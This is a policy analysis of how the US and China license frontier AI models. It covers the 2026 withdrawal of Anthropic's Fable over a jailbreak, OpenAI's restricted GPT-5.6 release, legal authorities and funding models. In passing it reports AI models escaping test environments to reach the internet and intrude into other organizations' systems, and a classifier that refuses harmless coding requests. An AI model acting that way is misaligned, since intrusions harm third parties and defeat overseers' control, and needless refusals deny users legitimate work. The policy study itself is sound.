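On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Commerce withdrew the rest of the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to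 future models, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests.

These promises look a lot like license conditions. Lutnick's June 26 letter referred to progress in the talks, Anthropic's commitment to work on standards, and an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In export control, diversion means goods reach someone other than the approved buyer. Another developer reading the letter would not learn how strong its own safeguards had to be.

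### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The government approached OpenAI earlier in the process. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked the company to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first such request to an American developer before a launch. The next day, OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access to the model (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

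OpenAI complied but publicly argued, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company called its cooperation a short-term step toward a wide release and wanted a repeatable process for later models.

Testers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced the public launch on July 7 and released the model on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of July 8 described the launch as having a green light from the administration, but a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted." In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Sam Altman spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott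 Bessent.

The official may have been right about the law, but the request came 13 days after the Anthropic takedown. The Center for American Progress considers the program voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that resisted. Nobody has tested this by refusing. Two cases are too few to show whether the administration would use export controls against every developer that declined a request, or only against one it already distrusted.

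### An unpublished framework and a public accord

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was finished but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

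Public alarm about AI grew in September, after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning and several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight: companies are to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee everything.

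The accord does not require approval before a model is released. It has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump then set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but as of early October it had not been given a role in enforcing the accord (El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*).

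The task force met the companies on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, CNA reported. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't settle what the auditor may examine or what happens if the auditor finds a dangerous model.

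CAISSI has become less independent and less visible. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Some people who spoke to the news agency thought being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. It might, but White House staff would also be better placed to soften a finding before anyone else saw it.

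### Trigger and evidence

The American arrangement does worst on the first of the six tests of feasibility. A developer can't tell from public information whether its next model will need review. In June an administration official told Axios that, as a rough rule, anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a release.

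It makes sense for the NSA to keep its test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train a model to score just under the limit. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules stated encryption limits in bits for decades while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The NSA could at least publish which kinds of ability trigger a review and who may challenge its decision.

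A test of ability is still a better trigger than a computing threshold, but the NSA's test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. Amodei's proposal for outside testing also covered biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research.

The evidence in the Fable case was weak. Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with less capable models and found that many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable had shown how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If so, removing Fable took no capability away from an attacker who knew about the other models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought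 the government's reaction was disproportionate.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The government may also have had intelligence that it couldn't share, and Fox Business reported that officials believed the technique unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If they were right, comparisons with weaker models would miss the danger. CAISSI's testers could have settled the matter, but CAISSI has not published its findings, so the public has only Anthropic's summary. According to that summary, the testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which would suggest that the original release was acceptable.

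The GPT-5.6 review was better in one respect, because government testers examined the model before its public release. But neither case had an agreed scale for judging weaknesses in a model's safeguards. On June 30, the day before Fable returned, Anthropic proposed a scale it had started to draft with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards) on how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily people could find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. An agency could adopt such a scale, but would need its own staff to do the scoring.

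### Speed and errors

Officials moved quickly in both cases. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to public release in 13 days, and Fable was unavailable for 19, whereas BIS took an average of 62 days per export application in 2025. But BIS handles about 30,000 applications a year, and these two cases had the attention of cabinet secretaries. Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director joined calls with Anthropic on June 12. Officials this senior could hardly do this for every new version from every developer.

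There is also no reliable deadline. De Mooy objects that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension, or what follows when they run out. She would let the developer release the model after 30 days unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. Officials who review only a few frontier models a year are less likely than BIS to let an application through unread. Automatic release would still be unwise when testers had found something alarming and needed another week.

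The Fable directive was either a useful precaution or a false refusal that affected hundreds of millions of users. If it was a mistake, it was a serious one, partly because the order came after release. Companies had already built the model into their work, and allies lost a tool they used for cyber defense. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that the administration was also running a program to promote exports of American AI to those allies. If officials had objected when Anthropic first told them about the release, they could have delayed it without taking the model away from anyone.

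The new classifier made some of the errors harder to see. Anthropic now refuses more harmless requests from programmers to block a technique that it considers nearly harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1 request in 10,000 is a real attempt at an attack, and a stricter classifier wrongly stops an extra 1% of the rest. That is about 100 more harmless requests stopped for every attempted attack, whether or not the old classifier would have caught the attack. A regulator that asks for stricter safeguards should count these refusals against its decision, just as it would count a delayed release.

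The case shows that an order to withdraw a model can work if the developer has kept the model on its own or its partners' computers. Less than five hours after the letter arrived, nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable.

### Independence and resources

The most serious worry about the American arrangement is that it may not be politically independent. The administration was already in court over its attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a dispute about military uses of the company's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models may need licensing, but calls the result the worst version of licensing and says it is unclear whether officials wanted to reduce a risk or hurt a company they disliked. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said the two disputes were unrelated.

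Officials also restricted OpenAI, a company they got on with, which is some evidence that their treatment of Anthropic wasn't purely a vendetta. But they made a request to OpenAI before its launch and, by OpenAI's account, supported its plan to release the model widely soon afterwards, while they gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice and then imposed an export ban. If officials' accounts are right, the companies also behaved differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in treatment came from politics. Written reasons in both cases would have made that easier to judge.

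Rivals may also influence the process. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also develops its own AI, and most of the other companies that called the White House have not been publicly identified. Competitors' reports are often useful because competitors have the skill to find flaws and a reason to look. An agency should record who sent such a report and, except in an emergency, test it independently before acting on it.

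The list of trusted partners creates another opening for favoritism. De Mooy reports that about 100 organizations had early access by August, and that the government had not published its criteria. A bank or software company on the list can repair its systems weeks before a competitor. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to only one political party. Stout worries that officials might use a review to pressure a developer over lawful content. Neither has accused the administration of doing these things, but outsiders would have trouble finding out under a secret framework.

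It was also unclear who was in charge. The NSA director has the central role on paper, but Commerce signed the Anthropic letter and White House offices made the request to OpenAI. In mid-June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described influence passing from two departing advisers to a wider group of officials. Members of Congress asked Commerce that month to identify its legal authority for the letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

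CAISSI, which has a budget of $10 million a year, relied on OpenAI's experts during the GPT-5.6 tests and will rely partly on Anthropic's staff and computing power in future tests. A developer's help makes tests faster and often better, since its engineers know how to get the most out of the model, but it also gives the developer some control over what the testers see.

The critics disagree about the remedy. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants a statute, and OpenAI wants a repeatable process. Stout would rather keep review voluntary, and doubts that each new model adds enough risk to justify a separate federal decision. The Fable evidence supports his doubt if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was fair, but later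 models may improve in larger steps.

### China's filing system

China publishes its rules, and its system handles far more models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice this covers most chatbots for the general public. Providers must complete the procedure, which officials call filing, before opening a service to the public, so it works much like a release license.

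The measures do not cover research, a company's internal use of a model, or services that people in mainland China can't use. A business that builds a product on a model already on file usually needs only a simpler registration with the local office of the CAC. The regulator can therefore concentrate on the underlying models, which avoids much of the workload that ControlAI's application license would create.

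*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from 2024, sets the tests. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, violations of business ethics and invasion of privacy. The provider tests its own service or hires someone to do it. The document became the basis of a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

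| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

The test in the third row is a good idea for any licensing agency. Without it, a provider could pass with a service that refused nearly everything, and the regulator would not notice the false refusals.

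The provider sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, which examines them and tries out the service. The national office then does its own review. The process has no published deadline, and applicants commonly wait several months. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), that the company failed the first time for unclear reasons and took months to pass. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until the end of August, when the first group of services were approved.

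By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing, 238 of them during that year. Local offices had registered another 105 products built on filed models. The CAC counts only services that pass, so these figures, like BIS's averages, leave out applicants that are still waiting or have given up.

These numbers show that a government can review hundreds of AI services a year before release without stopping its industry. They are little evidence of whether it could recognize a dangerous ability, because China's tests mainly sample how a service answers questions on forbidden subjects. To test for hacking ability, experts must work on a model for days or weeks, often with its safeguards removed, to find the most it can do. The 2024 document also urges providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but it sets no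 pass mark for any of these.

The pass marks would be far too loose for such dangers. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass the first test. That may be tolerable for rude or politically unwelcome remarks, which each do limited damage. But if a model gave usable help with a weapon once in every 1,000 attempts on average, a test of 1,000 questions would have about a 37% chance of turning up no such answer, and the model would pass even if one turned up.

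### Models from abroad and incidents before release

Neither country's system can stop people from downloading a capable model published elsewhere. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The estimate uses general benchmark scores, so the gap in a particular ability, such as hacking, could be longer or shorter.

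If a three-month lag also held for dangerous abilities, refusing a release in the United States would leave about three months before anyone could download something similar. That is enough time to repair many systems, which was the administration's stated purpose in June. A lag that short would not justify holding a model back for a year. If Chinese developers kept to their schedule, delaying every new American model by 30 days for review would also shorten the American lead by about a third.

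Export controls were an odd tool for this problem. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) notes that Anthropic's model never left the United States, because foreign customers used it over the internet, while open-weight models had so far not been subject to export restrictions. The government applied its strongest control to a model that the developer could switch off at any time. China's filing rules leave a similar gap, since they cover services for the mainland public but apparently not the publication of a model's files for developers to download.

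Requiring a license only for release also comes too late to prevent accidents during a developer's internal work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. A release license would not have applied to these tests. The American framework lets developers consult the government about unfinished models but doesn't require them to.

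Preventing such incidents takes controls on training and testing. OpenAI described its own in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access, can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. A licensing agency could make these precautions a condition of a development license, and it would then need inspectors to visit the developer and check that the precautions work.

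## Legal analyses of the power to refuse

The Commerce Department withdrew Fable in June 2026 under export law, which Congress wrote mainly for things that cross a border. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while the 2023 executive order was in force, had concluded that the government couldn't build a full licensing system for AI with its existing powers. An order against one company is easier to defend than a full licensing system, but lawyers have doubts about such orders too.

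### Whether access to a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually works from a published list of items, but it can also require a license for a particular export by sending a single company an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that the requirement applies immediately, without public comment, and that BIS had earlier used such letters to block chip sales to China.

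Commerce gave two legal grounds for the Anthropic letter, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first is the 2018 act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a BIS rule on exports that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about those services, but it calls a license requirement for every foreign person worldwide unprecedented.

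Commerce has its strongest claim over a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run a copy, so giving them to a foreign national probably counts as releasing technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send a question over the internet and get an answer.

The government's best argument is that when Fable writes attack code for someone abroad, the code itself may be information necessary to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, and the user has plainly received it. Commerce could then defend a complete ban by showing that Anthropic's filters didn't reliably block such answers. But Commerce put the license requirement on the models, not on particular answers, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't specify which controlled items the models would help make.

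Commerce could also argue that access to a model gradually gives the model away, because a rival can send it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

The best argument against Commerce is that BIS used to treat remote use of software as a service, not an export. It took that position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also covers source code but not object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from object code to source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that there is no reason to treat distillation, which is also laborious, more strictly.

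In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS lacks the power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. But BIS's November 2026 chip rule still controls remote use only indirectly, through licenses to ship the chips.

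The critics probably have the better argument about access in general. The argument about dangerous answers is more promising for the government, but it would support a narrower order than the one Commerce issued. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the last controls a week later, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

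Export law is weakest against open-source releases, which can't be undone. It generally exempts software that anyone may obtain and pass on, so LawAI concludes that BIS generally can't stop the publication of open-source software. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might use this exemption too, because Fable was so widely available. But Anthropic's stronger argument is that customers never receive the model, which makes it hard to claim that the model was published.

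Sanctions law is no easier to use. It covers some cloud services but exempts "informational materials", and Legion argues that Fable falls within that exemption.

### When a license restrains speech

A new statute could settle what counts as an export, but it couldn't override the First Amendment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of prior restraint. The classic kind forbids a particular publication, as when the government tried in 1971 to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government has to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", which it failed to do in that case.

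An administrative prior restraint requires people to get permission before they speak. Courts may accept one if it has clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. Mark and Scher think a license to release AI models would be this kind of restraint.

But releasing a model must first count as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training code, because engineers write it and discuss it with each other. They expect no protection for weights, which nobody reads and which work as instructions to a machine. They think text someone produces with a model is probably protected as that person's speech, and that readers have a right to receive it.

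Their conclusion about weights is less secure than they suggest. They read the 1999 Bernstein opinion as denying protection to object code, which weights resemble. But the case involved only source code, the judges left object code undecided, and the court later withdrew the opinion. If outputs are protected, a court might also protect weights in order to protect the outputs, just as it would closely scrutinize a law requiring a license to own a printing press.

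The standard of scrutiny depends on what officials test. If they refuse a license because of the content of a model's output, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a rule narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. If they refuse because of what the software does, regardless of the ideas it expresses, a court would more likely apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a rule that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

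Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to involve both standards. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network is mostly about function, while testing whether it will explain how to make a pathogen is about content. An agency might therefore find it easier to defend refusing a license over hacking than over biological weapons, even if the biological danger were greater.

Courts have often upheld restrictions on what software does. Mark and Scher cite cases about exports of nuclear-reactor simulation software and computer files for making untraceable guns. They also rely on a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. That decision helps show that preventing future harm can be a compelling interest. It gives weaker support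 for refusing a release, because the charity wanted to work directly with named groups, while a developer publishes a model for everyone and most users are harmless.

The burden of proof is a more serious problem. Mark and Scher describe a system in which companies must demonstrate safety before release, as ControlAI also proposes. But one of their four safeguards requires the government to justify a refusal. They argue that a license wouldn't need the safeguards if a court considered it content-neutral, but admit that a court may not. A court could therefore strike down a law that let officials refuse a license whenever the evidence was inconclusive.

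In 2025 Mark and Scher also worried that judges would find the dangers of AI too speculative. The government now has better evidence, at least about hacking. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. A licensing requirement would probably survive a court challenge if officials tested for specific, serious abilities like this one and refused licenses only on evidence of them.

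### Why a new agency needs a clear statute

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal because the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorize it. Licensing frontier AI would almost certainly be important enough for the doctrine to apply, though judges may read national-security laws more broadly.

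Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have also had to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency's reading. They may still find that reading persuasive, but they consider, among other things, whether it has been consistent over time, and BIS's old opinions on remote software would count against BIS.

The Defense Production Act is a doubtful substitute. The 2023 executive order relied on it to make developers report on their models. Mark and Scher argue that the act exists to secure supplies for national defense, so it might support a duty to report but hardly a ban on release. LawAI considered the legal objections to the reporting duty weak, but still thought the government unlikely to use the act for licensing.

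Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicts that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system with no plausible statutory basis. In June, Commerce did claim a statutory basis for its controls, and it lifted them before any court had ruled. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model may also decide not to sue. The weakness of the government's legal authority therefore does little to protect developers from a short-lived order.

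Export law makes a lawsuit harder still. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts that require public comment on new rules and let courts overturn arbitrary decisions. A company can argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it generally can't challenge how sensibly they weighed the evidence, which was the main dispute over Fable. The exemption lets the government impose export controls quickly, but it would become a weakness if a court treated a model's release as speech, because access to a court is one of the four safeguards.

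An ordinary agency, by contrast, can take eight months to issue a significant new rule, not counting the time to draft it and answer the comments. The rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days open for public comment, and another 90 days in a second review. The agency also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to send developers a standard questionnaire. Mark and Scher say this approval can take 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, because their total leaves out the final 60-day review.

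They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from these procedures. A complete exemption would be a mistake, since public comments are one way for outsiders to tell officials that a test doesn't work. Congress could instead let the agency issue temporary technical standards at once and take comments afterwards.

### The pending bills

None of the main federal bills would require approval before every release. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released in June 2026, would have placed duties on frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Its sponsors then split it up. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the rules on catastrophic risk went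 into the separate Frontier Act (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The table compares *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day in July.

| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent risk of a disaster with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million in damage |
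| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Time limit on orders | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding | None |
| Appeal within the government | Hearing, with a decision 30 days after the request | Petition within 48 hours; no answer after five days counts as a refusal |
| Appeal to a court | Final orders only, with narrow exceptions | Any order, if the developer files within 60 days |
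| Status in early December 2026 | In House committee, with a rewrite under way | Introduced, not enacted |

The Kill Switch Act could not have justified the Fable order on the evidence that Amazon supplied. The Act requires an actual incident and excludes structured testing, so a weakness that researchers found in a test would not qualify.

The Frontier Act comes closer to a power to refuse, because the Secretary could stop a model's development, release or internal use before any harm occurred. The Act includes several protections that were missing in June. The Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind an order and would bear the burden of justifying it at a hearing. But a court could not review a provisional order unless the developer argued that the law was unconstitutional. The Fable ban lasted 19 days, so under the Act the government could have imposed and lifted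 it before any court could examine the evidence.

The bill's definition of a frontier model is a bigger weakness. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a power to raise that threshold but not to lower it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer operations, so the definition would miss them.

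The gap would also undermine a useful clause that makes the bill the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. The clause would not protect developers of models below the threshold, so officials could still try an export letter against them. They could also try one against a larger model by giving a different reason, such as the risk of a foreign intelligence service using it.

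Obernolte had hoped for a vote by the full House in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was instead rewriting the Frontier Act and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. Any bill still pending in early January will expire. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

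### What a workable statute would contain

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Based on Mark and Scher's analysis, Congress would have to name the activities that need permission, including remote access and the publication of weights, so that no agency has to stretch the word "export" to cover them. It would also have to list the harms that justify a refusal. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical parameters that concern the government, and a new agency could do the same.

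The statute could divide the burden of proof between developers and the agency. Developers would have to supply test results and give officials access to the model, and an application lacking either would be incomplete. Once the agency had the evidence, it would have to decide by a deadline and justify any refusal in writing. This approach is less cautious than making developers prove that a model is safe, but courts are more likely to uphold it.

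A refused developer would need quick access to a judge who could see the classified evidence, even while the order was provisional. The Frontier Act's expiry dates are worth copying because they would require officials to make a new finding to keep a model off the market. Mark and Scher also want the law to make clear when a developer gains a right to proceed. Except in an emergency, withdrawing a license that customers already depend on should probably require more process than refusing a first application.

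Finally, Congress has to create an agency that can do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the jobs that the bill would give a new under secretary, including licensing outside auditors, reviewing incident reports, revising the thresholds and advising on emergency orders. Without the people or money for these jobs, an office would miss its deadlines even if Congress wrote them well.

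## Who pays: comparisons of fee-funded and tax-funded agencies

Congress can fund a licensing agency from taxes, through an annual appropriation, or let the agency charge user fees to the companies it regulates. The choice affects how quickly the agency works and whether it stays open when Congress fails to pass a budget. It may also affect which applications the agency approves. Of the five agencies in the table, only BIS licenses mainly dual-use exports, but the other four also review technical applications and can refuse them.

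| Agency | Main source of money | Typical figure | Rule on charging or spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Taxes | $235 million for fiscal 2026 | No fees for license applications |
| State Department's arms-export office | Registration fees and taxes | $3,000 to $4,000 a year per company, more for frequent exporters | Regulations set the fees |
| Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) | Application, issue and renewal fees | $5.16 billion expected in fiscal 2027 | Congress sets a spending limit each year |
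| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drug review | Fees and taxes | About $4.7 million for a full application in fiscal 2026 | Congress renews the fees every five years, alongside review deadlines |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Hourly and annual charges | $318 per staff hour in fiscal 2025 | Must recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities |

### BIS and the ban on license fees

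The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* bars the government from charging for submitting, processing or considering an export license application. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore depends on Congress for funding and often gets less than it wants. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* asked for $303 million, and Congress provided $235 million.

The White House (2026) has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027 and the equivalent of 1,051 full-time employees, up from 629. Enforcement would receive $179 million of the $215 million increase. Export Administration, which reviews applications, would grow from $82 million to $118 million, but more than half of that increase is for tariff investigations. According to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), BIS plans to spend $11.7 million on 38 positions for engineers and technical experts, whose license determinations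 would support enforcement cases.

The House Appropriations Committee backed the full $450 million. But a stopgap law kept agencies at roughly their 2026 budgets until December 11, and the Senate had passed none of the 2027 spending bills by late November, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

If Congress lifted the ban on application fees, a modest fee could pay for licensing. BIS spent about $75 million on Export Administration in fiscal 2025 and processed about 30,500 applications that year, or roughly $2,500 per application. That overstates the cost of a review, because the same employees also write rules and investigate imports. A chip company would hardly notice such a charge, but it could wipe out the profit on a small sale and tempt a small exporter to ship without a license.

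Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that more enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, more than it received from Congress that year. But fines generally go to the Treasury, and they would be an unsteady source of income. A single settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials was $252 million, more than BIS's budget for 2026. An agency funded by fines would also lose income when companies obeyed the rules.

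### What the patent office may do with its fees

The USPTO is funded by fees, but it still needs Congress's permission to spend them. Before 2011, Congress set most patent fees by statute and sometimes limited the office to spending less than it collected. *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026) cites audited accounts showing that more than $1 billion in fees from fiscal 1992 to 2012 never became available to the office. Kappos, who ran the USPTO from 2009 to 2013, also described how the office froze hiring and suspended training when fee income fell in the 2009 recession, because it had no meaningful reserve. Between the start of fiscal 2010 and May 2010, it lost 127 examiners and replaced nine.

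A 2011 law let the USPTO set its own fees and created a fund for money collected above the spending limit. The fund seems to work. In fiscal 2025 the office collected about $324 million more than it was allowed to spend, and the money became available the following year. The office has also built up a reserve, which USPTO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026) projects will hold $1.8 billion at the end of fiscal 2027, enough for more than four months of spending. USPTO Director John Squires told Congress that the office stayed open on its reserves throughout the 43-day government shutdown in 2025.

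Reserves matter more than fees for keeping an agency working through a shutdown. The FDA can keep reviewing drug applications with fees it has already collected, but it can't accept new applications that require a fee until its funding resumes. Tax-funded agencies can have reserves too. BIS's 2027 budget request would set no deadline for spending $180 million, so a funding lapse need not stop all its work.

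Fees have not freed the USPTO from political pressure either. Its power to set them was due to expire in September 2026, and Congress extended it only until December. Legis1's *Patent Office Faces December Deadline In Reform Debate* (2026) reports that Representative Darrell Issa, who chairs the responsible House subcommittee, wanted to discuss the terms of renewal, including changes to how the office turns away challenges to existing patents. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Hank Johnson, objected that this would make a normally bipartisan measure controversial. Lidgett's *USPTO Committee Wants Agency To Keep Fee-Setting Powers* (2026) reports that a federal advisory committee favored renewal. Similarly, the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge for chemical reviews ran only to December 11 (National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026)).

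A temporary fee power therefore gives legislators a regular opportunity to demand something in return. A permanent one would remove that opportunity, but Congress would also lose a chance to check whether the fees were reasonable. The patent fee process has other checks, including a public hearing and a waiting period during which Congress can block a change. Kappos estimates that the whole process takes about two years, which is too slow for an AI agency whose costs could double in that time.

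### Whether fee income leads to approvals

Under the fees that took effect in January 2025, a large company pays $2,000 to have an ordinary patent application filed, searched and examined. If the USPTO grants the patent, the company pays another $1,290, and then $14,470 in renewal fees if it keeps the patent for the full term. The office can therefore earn almost eight times as much after a grant as before it. If examining an application costs more than $2,000, owners of existing patents have to cover the difference.

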